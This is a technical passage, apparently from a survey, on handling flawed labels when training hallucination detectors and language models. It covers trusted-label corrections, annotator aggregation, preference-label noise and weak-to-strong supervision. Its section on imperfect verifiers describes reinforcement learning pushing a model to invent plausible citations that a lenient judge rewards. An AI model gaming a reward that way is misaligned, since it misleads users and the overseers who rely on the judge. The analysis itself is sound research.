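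Pickler and colleagues also tried tuning the detectors on a small sample whose errors were known. Even with a sample of 10% of the training set, the averaged margin's miss rate fell only from 23.3% to 22.3% on the majority-vote labels, and it hardly changed on Clothing1M. The clustering method's miss rate fell much further, from 44.5% to 26.2% with a 1% sample, but was still higher than the averaged margin's. They conclude that it is probably better to check the examples an untuned detector flags than to check a sample for tuning. A developer would still have to decide how many flagged examples to check, whereas the benchmark used the true noise rate to set that number.

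### Difficult examples and wrong labels

A disagreement between classifier and label, like a large loss, may reflect a difficult example rather than a wrong label. How often it does depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose that 15% of the labels in a hallucination dataset are wrong, that a detector is wrong on 25% of the answers, and that the two kinds of error are independent. With two classes, the prediction differs from the label when exactly one of them is wrong. The label is the wrong one for 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 11% of the answers, and the prediction is for 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 21%. About 35% of the disagreements are therefore label errors. If the detector were wrong on 5% of the answers, the share would be 77%.

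Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the detector's mistakes, because an answer that confuses the labeller may also confuse the detector. When both make the same mistake, the detector finds no disagreement. In an extreme case from Clothing1M, one class has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones among the images with verified labels, and most detectors did no better than chance on that class.

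The false alarms are often unusual examples. One in the test-set audit was a photograph taken from inside a cockpit and correctly labelled as an aeroplane. In Amazon's product reviews, confident learning flagged the one-star rating on the review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" because a simple word-based classifier missed the sarcasm. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that confident learning's flags on CIFAR-10 did not match the errors people recognised.

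These false alarms only take up time if a person reviews the flags, but if a program deletes the flagged examples, the classifier loses unusual cases from its training data, as it does under small-loss selection. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, try to separate mislabeled examples from unusual ones by adding other evidence, such as whether similar examples have the same label. They tested this only on symmetric noise, so the tests do not cover the plausible mistakes people make.

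Replacing suspect labels automatically can reinforce the model's own mistakes, as bootstrapping can. To limit this, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, wait until the training loss has settled, then blend the model's predictions with the recorded labels in small steps. On Clothing1M and five image and text datasets labelled by automatic tools, this reduced the error rate by about a quarter on average.

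## Experiments that add trusted or repeated labels

A developer of a hallucination detector can usually afford many cheap labels and a few reliable ones. The developer can use the reliable labels to estimate the cheap labeller's error rates, which can't be done with the cheap labels alone. In experiments, using reliable labels this way helps most when the errors are systematic, as an LLM judge's are likely to be.

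### Gold loss correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, propose a method called gold loss correction ("gold" labels are trusted ones):

1. Train a classifier on the cheap labels, so that it predicts the probability of each recorded label.
2. Run it on the trusted examples and average its predictions separately for each correct class. Each average is one row of the transition matrix.
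3. Train a new classifier on all the data, using forward correction for the cheap labels and the ordinary loss for the trusted ones.

Suppose the trusted set has three hallucinated answers, and the classifier predicts that the judge would flag them with probabilities of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.69. Their average, 0.82, is the estimate of how often the judge catches hallucinations.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured test error at noise levels from 0% to 100% and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, they kept 5% of the labels (2,500 images) as the trusted set. When all the mislabeled images in a class got the same wrong label, the average error was 53.3% with ordinary training, 38.6% with forward correction, which estimates the noise matrix without trusted labels, and 6.6% with gold loss correction, which uses them. When the errors were spread evenly across classes, the two corrections had nearly the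 same average error (9.1% and 9.0%), so the trusted labels added almost nothing.

The tests on two-class text data are closer to hallucination detection. With about 390 trusted sentences from film reviews, gold loss correction cut the average error under flipped labels from 50.2% to 24.9%. But most of that gain must come from noise levels at which more than half of the labels were wrong. In a second version, at most half were wrong, and the error fell only from 27.5% to 24.2%. Both versions used symmetric noise, so neither tested a labeller whose error rate differs between the two classes.

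Hendrycks and colleagues also took labels from a weak image classifier, which resembles using an LLM judge because the errors depend on the example. Only 40% of these labels were correct. The correction lowered the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 500 trusted images, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 5,000.

Step 2 can go wrong in hallucination detection because it infers the judge's error rates from the features of the trusted answers. This works if the features determine the correct label, as they nearly do for photographs, but a probe's activations don't. Suppose that, given the features, the probability of hallucination averages 0.61 for hallucinated answers and 0.21 for sound ones. For the judge with a miss rate of 18% and a false-alarm rate of 29%, the classifier's predictions then average 0.29 + 0.53 × 0.61 = 0.61 for hallucinated answers and 0.29 + 0.53 × 0.21 = 0.40 for sound ones, whereas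 the judge actually flags them at rates of 0.82 and 0.29. A detector trained with the resulting matrix flags answers whose probability of hallucination exceeds 0.41. The right cut-off is 0.50, and training without any correction would give 0.40. The developer can avoid this error by running the judge on the trusted answers and counting its mistakes.

### Weighting each example

Gold loss correction uses the same error rates for every answer in a class. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, instead give each cheaply labelled example its own weight, which they recalculate at every step of training:

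1. Take a batch of cheaply labelled examples and make a trial training step.
2. Calculate how the loss on the trusted examples would change if each cheap example counted slightly more in that step.
3. Give a weight of zero to examples that would raise the trusted loss. Weight the others by how much they would lower it, and scale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Undo the trial step and make a real one with these weights.

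The quantity in step 2 depends on the dot product of two gradients, one for the trusted examples and one for the example with the cheap label. For a linear probe, an answer's gradient is (p − y)**h**, where **h** holds the activations, p is the predicted probability of hallucination, and y is 1 if the label is "hallucinated" and 0 otherwise. Suppose p is still 0.5 for every answer and the only trusted answer is a hallucination with activations (1, 2). Its gradient is (−0.5, −1).

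| Activations | Cheap label | Gradient | Dot product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Hallucinated | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | Hallucinated | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1) | Sound | (1, 0.5) | −1 | 0 |

The last answer resembles the trusted hallucination but has the opposite label, so it has no influence on this step. If the answer really is sound, the method has discarded a correct label.

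On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and 1,000 trusted images, reweighting raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%. However, Ren and colleagues found that random weights, which need no trusted images, reached 86.1%. The trusted images mattered more when the noise changed 40% of the labels to a single "background" class, much as a careless checker marks hallucinations as sound. With only 100 trusted images, reweighting reached 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for random weights. But stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same 100 images is simpler and reached 85.2%. Reweighting also takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

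*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small network, trained on the trusted set, that computes each example's weight from its loss. The paper compares several methods, each given 1,000 trusted images, and the table shows their test accuracy at 40% noise. "Flip" means that each mislabeled image is given the label of one of two similar classes.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Fine-tuned on trusted images | Ren and colleagues | Meta-Weight-Net | Gold loss correction |
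|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 68.1% | 80.5% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 70.8% | 74.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.5% | 60.8% | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 43.0% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% | 62.2% |

Like small-loss selection, Meta-Weight-Net relies only on an example's loss. That may explain why it did worse than gold loss correction on flipped labels, which a network learns easily. On Clothing1M, it reached 73.7% accuracy with 7,000 trusted images, slightly below the 74.3% that MentorMix reached without trusted images.

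### What later work found about reweighting

An earlier proof had cast doubt on reweighting in general. If every weight stays above zero, a large enough network still ends up fitting all the labels, including the wrong ones. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that a trusted set can push the weights of mislabelled examples all the way to zero, but that the effect may not last. In their analysis, the weight of example i changes in proportion to

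uᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) uⱼ,

where the sum runs over the trusted examples, u is the prediction minus the label, and K measures how similar the network finds two examples. At first, correctly labelled examples gain weight and mislabelled ones fall to zero. They stay there while the network learns the trusted examples. Once it has fitted those, every uⱼ is close to zero, the signal disappears, and mislabelled examples can regain weight.

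The proof covers very wide networks with two classes. It also assumes that examples are similar within a class and dissimilar across classes. This is a strong assumption for hallucinations, since an invented citation may have little in common with a wrong date.

The predicted decline occurred on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, where Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy fell from 85.6% at its best epoch to 74.5% at its last. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and compares each example's features directly with those of 2,000 trusted images. It reached 87.0%. On the "worst" human labels of CIFAR-10N, their method reached 85.6%, well below the 92.6% that Wei and colleagues reported for DivideMix, which uses no trusted labels in training, so having a trusted set does not remove the need for a good way of using the unlabelled images.

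In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) used 1,000 trusted images to train a second network that corrects the noisy labels. They compared nine methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same small image classifier. Their method had the best average rank on both datasets. Gold loss correction, published eight years earlier, came second on both and took a third as long to train as their method. Meta-Weight-Net scored only 71.6% on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, far below the 89.3% that Shu and colleagues had measured with a larger network, so these rankings depend heavily on the set-up.

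Gold loss correction scored 47.6% on CIFAR-100 with 40% flipped labels, against 58.1% for the new method. It had to estimate a matrix with 100 rows from ten trusted images per class. For a hallucination detector, it would need to estimate only two error rates, which favours it if the noise is close to class-conditional.

### Combining several labels

A developer without trusted labels can collect several cheap labels for each answer and take a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 77% of the time, as in TRIVIA+, and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 87% of the time.

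A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that gives each annotator a separate transition matrix and estimates it without any trusted labels. It uses expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with the majority vote as a provisional label for each answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates, and the share of hallucinations, as though the provisional labels were correct.
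3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is hallucinated. These probabilities are the new provisional labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose half of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and annotators A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time on both classes. The developer doesn't know these rates and sees only the first two columns of the table.

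| Flagged by | Answers | Majority vote | Final probability of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 220 | Hallucinated | 0.98 |
| A and B | 150 | Hallucinated | 0.96 |
| A and C | 70 | Hallucinated | 0.77 |
| B and C | 60 | Hallucinated | 0.40 |
| A only | 60 | Sound | 0.60 |
| B only | 70 | Sound | 0.23 |
| C only | 150 | Sound | 0.04 |
| Nobody | 220 | Sound | 0.02 |

Measured against the majority vote, annotators A, B and C appear to be right 88%, 86% and 70% of the time. At these rates, an answer flagged only by B and C has a 66% chance of being hallucinated. Further rounds bring the estimates to the true rates of 90%, 80% and 60%. That chance then falls to 40%, so A's label now overrides the other two. Accuracy rises from 87.6% with the majority vote to 90%.

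The estimates of the annotators' accuracies can be correct without trusted labels because they must match how often the annotators agree. A and B agree on 74% of the answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If errors are independent and equally likely in both classes, and each annotator is right more often than not, only one set of accuracies would produce these rates of agreement.

### When annotators share mistakes

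The model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, which fails if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose A is a person who is right 90% of the time, and B and C are LLM judges that are right 75% of the time and always give the same verdict. The majority vote always matches the judges' verdict, so in step 2 the judges appear to be perfect and A appears to be right only 70% of the time. The algorithm stops there, with labels that are 75% correct, although A's labels alone are 90% correct.

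Judges built on the same model, or given the same misleading prompt, are likely to share many errors, though two real judges will rarely agree on everything. People share errors too, as the CIFAR-10N workers did.

Difficult answers can also lead judges to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly flagged 65% of sound answers about long passages and 17% of other sound answers. If three such judges make independent errors on passages of a given length, a majority vote lowers the false-alarm rate to 8% on the other answers but raises it to 72% on long passages.

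A small trusted set would expose both problems. In the example with two identical judges, even 50 answers with trusted labels would probably show that A is more accurate. The developer could also treat each combination of votes as a single label and count how often the trusted answers with that combination are hallucinations, which doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent.

### How many trusted answers to buy

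The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for estimating the judge's miss rate (18%) and false-alarm rate (29%) from a random sample of answers with trusted labels. It assumes that 35% of answers are hallucinated.

| Trusted answers | Hallucinated among them | Margin for miss rate | Margin for false-alarm rate | Typical error in corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
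| 50 | about 18 | ±18 | ±16 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 35 | ±13 | ±11 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 175 | ±6 | ±5 | 0.019 |

The last column shows the typical error in the corrected threshold, which was 0.555 instead of 0.5 in the theory section. With 50 trusted answers, that error is 0.061, larger than the correction of 0.055, so the correction may do as much harm as good. It is somewhat useful with 100 trusted answers and clearly worthwhile with 500. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated, 100 trusted answers would contain about five hallucinations, and the margin for the miss rate would be about ±34 points.

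With 500 trusted answers, the developer can also check whether the noise is class-conditional. If a quarter of the sound answers concern long passages, the sample has about 81 such answers. That is enough to measure the judge's 65% false-alarm rate on long passages to within about 10 percentage points and easily distinguish it from 17%.

Rykov and colleagues report that a human label costs about 50 cents and a GPT-4o label less than a cent. At those prices, a developer could spend $1,000 on 2,000 human labels, or spend $250 on 500 trusted human labels and $750 on about 98,000 machine labels. If the machine had this judge's error rates and the noise were class-conditional, the machine labels would be equivalent to about 27,000 correct ones. The second plan depends on the human labels being good enough to trust. Huang and colleagues paid specialists nearly $20 per claim, and at that rate 500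 trusted labels would cost about $10,000.

### New answers or second opinions

Once the trusted set is large enough, the developer must choose between labelling new answers and relabelling old ones. By the formula in the theory section, n labels with symmetric noise and error rate η are worth n(1 − 2η)² correct ones. If annotators are right 77% of the time, labelling 3,000 answers once each is worth about 875 correct labels. Spending the same money on three votes for each of 1,000 answers gives labels that are 87% correct, worth only about 535. By this measure, labelling new answers is the better use of the money whenever annotators are right more than half the time. Relabelling makes more sense when answers are scarce, or when producing one costs more than labelling it.

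In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested this trade-off with a budget of 12,000 labels. They used four text datasets with several human labels per example, covering offensive language, logical inference between sentences, sentiment and question answering. They trained three models of different sizes on each dataset. Labelling 12,000 examples once always beat labelling 4,000 examples three times. Average accuracy was 81.5% versus 80.4% for offensive language, and 58.7% versus 56.9% for inference.

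As a compromise, they also labeled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the largest losses. This averaged 81.6% for offensive language and 59.1% for inference, only 0.1 and 0.4 points better than using the whole budget on new examples. With the largest model, it was 0.6 points worse for offensive language.

Targeted relabelling had little room to improve results in these tests, because training on the datasets' own aggregated labels for all 12,000 examples gave only 82.0% and 59.6%. It might help more with noisier labels, if the second opinions do not repeat the original mistakes. However, the relabelled examples cannot also serve as the trusted set for estimating error rates. The developer chose them because their labels looked wrong, so they would make the labeller seem less accurate than it is.

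## Experiments on language models trained with flawed labels

Most of the image classifiers in the experiments above learned everything from flawed labels. A hallucination detector, by contrast, usually starts from a language model already trained on billions of words, and its developers use labels only to fine-tune it. This pretraining protects a model well against random label errors, but much less against errors that depend on the wording of the text.

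### Random flips and keyword rules

An early study, *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), already showed this difference clearly. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify texts by topic or sentiment. They flipped labels at random in AG-News (108,000 news articles on four topics) and IMDB (about 21,000 film reviews, positive or negative). They also used two small sets of headlines, 1,340 in Yorùbá and 2,045 in Hausa, with labels assigned from word lists. For example, one rule assigned the topic "Africa" to headlines that named an African country or capital. Labelling data with cheap automatic sources like these is called weak supervision.

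The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data. For early stopping, the researchers kept the version of BERT that scored best on held-out data with labels as noisy as the training labels.

| Dataset and wrong labels | Correct labels | Flawed labels, early stopping | Flawed labels, no early stopping | Best noise-handling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 40% random | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% | 92.5% |
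| AG-News, 70% random | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% | 86.6% |
| IMDB, 40% random | 94.0% | 85.9% | 65.1% | 89.4% |
| Yorùbá, 33% from word lists | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% | 66.0% |
| Hausa, 50% from word lists | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 46.6% |

BERT's accuracy fell by only nine points when 70% of the AG-News training labels were wrong. The correct topic was still the most common label in each class, with 30% of the labels compared with 23% for each wrong topic. On the Hausa data, BERT's accuracy fell by 37 points, which left it no more accurate than the word lists used to label the data.

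The noise-handling methods were Co-teaching, label smoothing (which moves part of each label's weight to the other classes) and two corrections based on a transition matrix, one of which used the true matrix. The best of them gained less than four points over early stopping under random flips and less than 1.5 points under weak supervision. On Hausa, none of them helped, and Co-teaching cut accuracy to 31.7%.

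The losses suggest why. Even when 70% of the AG-News labels were randomly flipped, ranking examples by their loss separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.9. With labels from word lists, the AUROC was much lower because BERT learned correct and wrong labels at similar rates. Dataset size may also matter, since AG-News has about 50 times as many examples, which gives errors more chance to average out. But there were enough Hausa headlines to reach 83.6% accuracy when their labels were correct.

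### Training on the clean validation labels

Researchers had reported better results than these for many weak-supervision methods. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) traced much of that success to the clean labels used for tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on eight English datasets whose training labels often came from simple rules, and compared plain fine-tuning with four more elaborate methods, including the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues.

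Every method beat the weak labels if the researchers tuned it on clean validation data. When they tuned on weakly labelled validation data instead, the methods barely beat the weak labels, and the chosen settings were no better than random ones. Systematic errors probably explain this. If a labelling rule makes the same mistakes in the training and validation sets, a model that copies the rule gets a high validation score.

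A developer who has clean labels can also train on them. A model fine-tuned only on ten clean examples per class beat COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, on three of four text classification datasets. COSINE used the same clean examples only for tuning. Finding names in text took more clean data, 50 sentences in one dataset and 400 in another.

The best simple method was to fine-tune on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones. It matched or beat the elaborate methods when those were also fine-tuned on the clean labels afterward. But with 50 clean examples per class, using weak labels as well improved results by less than 1% over using the clean examples alone on six of the eight datasets.

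For a hallucination detector, 50 examples per class would mean only 100 answers with trusted labels. That may be too few, since pretrained models already represent topic and sentiment well, while a subtle hallucination can differ from a correct answer by one date. Zhu, Shen and colleagues also found that the second step worked best when about half of the clean labels contradicted the weak ones, and much worse when more than 70% agreed. A judge with 75% accuracy would agree with about 75% of the labels in a random trusted sample. A developer might therefore add more answers that the judge mislabeled to the fine-tuning set, and keep a separate random sample to estimate the judge's error rates.

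### Larger models and machine-made labels

Later models are also vulnerable to random flips. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a set of positive and negative reviews. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2 (124 million parameters), from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2 (500 million) and from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2 (seven billion). The largest model lost the least accuracy, but the middle one lost more than the smallest. Llama-2 scored 95.1% with 30% of the labels flipped, higher than with correct labels, so small differences between these runs mean little. The researchers did not test any methods for handling noise.

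Errors in machine-made labels are more relevant to hallucination detection. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, had several LLMs label text and then trained BERT on the results. They compared plain fine-tuning with five robust methods, including their own, SiDyP, which works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the noisy labels and record how each text's internal representation moves during training. Treat as suspect the texts that stay furthest from others with the same label.
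2. Find the most similar texts among those that are not suspect, and use their labels as candidates for the correct label.
3. Train a second model to recover the correct label from the text and its noisy label. While the candidates are uncertain, give more weight to those that agree with this model's predictions.

The table gives test accuracy. The LLMs labelled the texts without seeing any examples, and the researchers tuned every method on noisy validation labels.

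| Task and source of labels | Accuracy of the source | Plain fine-tuning | Co-teaching | SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial claims (2 classes), Llama-3-70B | 89.9% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Question types (6 classes), Llama-3-70B | 81.8% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 84.8% |
| Relations between words (9 classes), Llama-3-70B | 47.5% | 51.6% | 52.5% | 64.3% |
| Relations between words, GPT-4o | 56.5% | 58.6% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
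| Relations between words, random flips | 50.0% | 65.1% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| Relations between words, expert-written rules | 82.5% | 84.1% | 79.0% | 85.9% |

About half of the labels were wrong both when they were flipped at random and when Llama-3-70B produced them, yet plain fine-tuning reached 65.1% with the flipped labels and only 51.6% with Llama's. Llama's mistakes reflected real similarities between the classes, and other LLMs made similar mistakes, so a majority vote of LLMs would repeat many of them.

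SiDyP did best in every row. The older methods were less dependable, and four of the five robust methods did worse than plain fine-tuning on labels from expert-written rules. SiDyP gained less on financial claims, the only task with two classes. Its gain was three points when Llama labelled without examples, and less than one point when the prompt included examples.

### Relabelling with a language model

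Some newer methods use an LLM to replace suspicious labels, which gives them information that older methods lack. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, NoiseAL, which divides the training data using the confidence and losses of BERT and a simpler network. GPT-3.5 then relabels the suspicious texts, and its prompt includes examples of similar texts whose labels appear correct.

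On questions with 20% of the labels changed to particular wrong classes, relabelling in the last round raised the number of correct labels among 915 suspicious ones from 133 to 907. NoiseAL also beat plain BERT and six older methods on every dataset in the main comparisons, including three with naturally occurring errors. On one of these, a set of questions with 39% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 78.8%.

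However, plain BERT may be too weak a baseline, because its scores in these tests almost equal those that Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues measured without early stopping. The table compares both sets of results for 40% random flips, although the experiments differ in some details.

| Dataset | Plain BERT (Yuan and colleagues) | BERT with early stopping (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 without training | NoiseAL |
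|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 84.4% | 92.4% | 82.9% | 93.1% |
| IMDB | 64.9% | 85.9% | 90.8% | 91.7% |

On AG-News, early stopping alone would have achieved nearly all of the improvement. On IMDB, GPT-3.5 was almost as accurate without any training data, so a developer could have ignored the flawed labels.

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, use the model that they are fine-tuning to clean its own training data:

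1. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after reasoning and reviewing its reasoning.
2. If both answers agree with the recorded one, the example counts as reliable.
3. For every other example, the model answers again with similar reliable examples in its prompt. A further prompt combines this answer with the reasoned one into a new label.
4. The researchers keep the half of the new labels in which the model is most confident, add the reliable examples and fine-tune the model on both.

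They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with errors injected into the labels. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and FPB, a test of classifying sentiment in financial news. The last column is for a version trained on the model's own labels, and its scores did not depend on the noise in the recorded labels.

| Dataset and noise rate | No fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | RobustFT | Model's own labels |
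|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 30% | 65.3% | 59.5% | 68.2% | 64.7% |
| MMLU, 70% | 65.3% | 37.3% | 67.6% | 64.7% |
| FPB, 30% | 75.5% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| FPB, 70% | 75.5% | 34.9% | 76.2% | 82.8% |

Plain fine-tuning on flawed answers often made the model worse than no fine-tuning, so experiments need the untuned model as a baseline. RobustFT beat both the untuned model and plain fine-tuning, but on FPB with 70% noise, using the model's own labels gave better results than cleaning the recorded ones.

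Both methods depend on a language model that usually answers correctly, which is a problem for hallucination labels. If the model has learned a common misconception, its direct answer and its reasoned answer may both repeat it, and RobustFT would then treat a correct label as suspect.

### Correcting machine labels in rounds

A developer can reduce this dependence by using the LLM only for the first set of labels. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) divide unlabelled texts into two groups according to whether an LLM labels them positive or negative. They need only the share of texts in each group that are actually positive, which they estimate from 50 labelled examples.

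For the judge in the theory section, 60% of flagged answers and 12% of the others are hallucinated, and the overall share is 35%. Let F_H be the average loss on flagged answers if they all had the label "hallucinated", and F_S if they all had the label "sound". Let U_H and U_S be the same averages for the unflagged answers. The method then minimises

0.64 F_H − 0.16 F_S − 0.29 U_H + 0.81 U_S.

This is the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues in another form, so it also assumes class-conditional noise. Multiplying their weights for flagged answers (1.34 and −0.34) by the flagged share of 0.476 gives 0.64 and −0.16, and the other two weights follow the same way.

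Negative losses can cause overfitting, so Asano and colleagues combine the two terms for each class and turn any negative total into a small positive penalty. They then use the resulting classifier to relabel all the texts, and repeat the process for five rounds.

They compared this method with plain training on the LLM's labels for detecting fake news, Romanian satire and unsafe chatbot answers. Their classifiers improved steadily on all three tasks, while plain training performed poorly on satire and safety. On three harder tasks, including classifying patents, they compared the method with LLMs that revised their own answers, but not with plain training. It did better than those LLMs, although the gains were limited in one fake-news test where only about 60% of the initial labels were correct.

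Estimating the shares from 50 labelled examples worked almost as well as knowing them exactly. This is surprising because if 24 of the 50 are in the flagged group, the 95% margin of error for a 60% share is about ±20 points. A developer with a different dataset may not be as lucky.

### Preference labels

Developers also train chatbots on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers a person preferred. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For an answer y₁ recorded as better than y₂, it computes

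z = β[ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))],

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss is −ln σ(z), where σ converts z to a probability as in a linear probe. Minimising it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one.

A wrong preference label swaps the two answers, which changes z to −z. This is binary label noise, so the corrected loss from the theory section carries over. If each preference is reversed with probability ε, robust DPO minimises

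[−(1 − ε) ln σ(z) + ε ln σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, the loss for the recorded preference gets a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the reversed preference gets −0.33. As before, the loss on a single pair can fall without limit as z grows.

A common alternative, conservative DPO, is a form of label smoothing. It adds the loss for the given label, weighted by 1 − ε, to the loss for the flipped label, weighted by ε. On a single pair, the total is lowest when σ(z), the model's probability for the labelled preference, equals 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, training on that pair stops increasing the model's preference once it reaches 80%. This avoids extreme confidence but does not remove the bias caused by wrong labels.

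*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proves a bound on how far a model trained with the robust loss can fall short of the best one. In the paper's two tests, which compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data, robust DPO did significantly better than both alternatives. One test trained Llama-2-7B and used GPT-4 as the evaluator. The correction assumes the same error rate for every pair, which is unlikely if annotators systematically prefer longer or more confident answers.

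More recent experiments use labels from a probe, whose errors depend on the text. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs, then trained five models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. The probe agreed with the original labels only 57–62% of the time, not far below the 63% agreement between human annotators.

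Even so, DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO on the 500 original labels for four of the five models. It also beat DPO on 1,000 original labels for four of the five, but lost to DPO on 2,500 for all five. This fits the earlier formula well. Labels that are 60% correct are worth (1 − 2 × 0.4)² = 4% as much as correct ones, so 50,000 of them would equal 2,000 original labels. But the formula assumes random errors, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

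Without label smoothing, the smallest model trained with DPO matched or beat its counterpart trained on all 50,000 original labels in 37% of comparisons. With smoothing of 0.4, it did so in 67%. Most of the improvement came from ties, which rose from 20% to 43%, while wins rose only from 17% to 25%. Such strong smoothing may simply keep a model close to its starting point.

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that another method, IPO, tolerates noise best, because IPO models trained on the probe's labels often beat those trained on the original labels. But on two other preference datasets, IPO models trained on the probe's labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten tests. If random labels work better than informative ones, beating models trained on the original labels is poor evidence that IPO tolerates noise.

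### Rewards from imperfect verifiers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for the answers it writes, often from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks each answer. The rewards are then another kind of noisy label. Suppose that the judge from the theory section gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the others. It accepts 71% of sound answers and 18% of hallucinated ones, so a model that hallucinates at rate h earns an average reward of

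0.71(1 − h) + 0.18h = 0.71 − 0.53h.

Hallucinating less always increases this reward, so if the judge's error rates are fixed, its mistakes slow learning but don't change which behaviour gets the highest reward.

This guarantee no longer holds if the error rates depend on the answer, and reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because the model influences which answers the judge evaluates. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of answers that contain a plausible invented citation, which is more than it accepts of typical sound answers. Training would then encourage the model to invent more citations. The judge's overall error rate would rise during training, so an estimate made beforehand would be too low. A developer would need to collect new trusted labels on the model's latest answers to notice the change.

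### Supervisors weaker than their students

The people who check a language model's output may know less about the subject than the model does. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, studied a version of this problem that they called weak-to-strong generalization. They used a small model as the supervisor and a large one as the student:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples. Its accuracy is the supervisor's score.
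2. Fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels. This gives the student's score.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This gives the ceiling.

The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. It recovered much less when the task was to predict human preferences between chatbot answers.

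To discourage the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the loss:

(1 − α) × (loss on the supervisor's label) + α × (loss on the student's own prediction, rounded to a definite class).

This loss is the hard bootstrapping of Reed and colleagues, with α in place of 1 − β. The two differ mainly in their settings. Reed and colleagues gave the network's own prediction a weight of only 0.2 on MNIST, whereas Burns and colleagues raised α to as much as 0.75 for their largest students. At 0.75, the student's prediction counted three times as much as its supervisor's label. With this loss, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks and performed at about the level of GPT-3.5.

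The method set the cut-off for rounding so that half of the predictions fell into each class, to keep the student from putting everything in one class. A hallucination dataset would need a different cut-off, because hallucinations are usually less common than sound answers. The confidence term also cannot correct a mistake that the student and the supervisor share.

A student model can outperform its supervisor without being the stronger model. Ye and colleagues trained plain BERT classifiers on data labelled by much larger LLMs, and the classifiers were more accurate than the LLMs in nine of ten tests on relations between words. Some of the LLMs' errors evidently averaged out. However, BERT did worse than its LLM supervisor at classifying question types and news topics.

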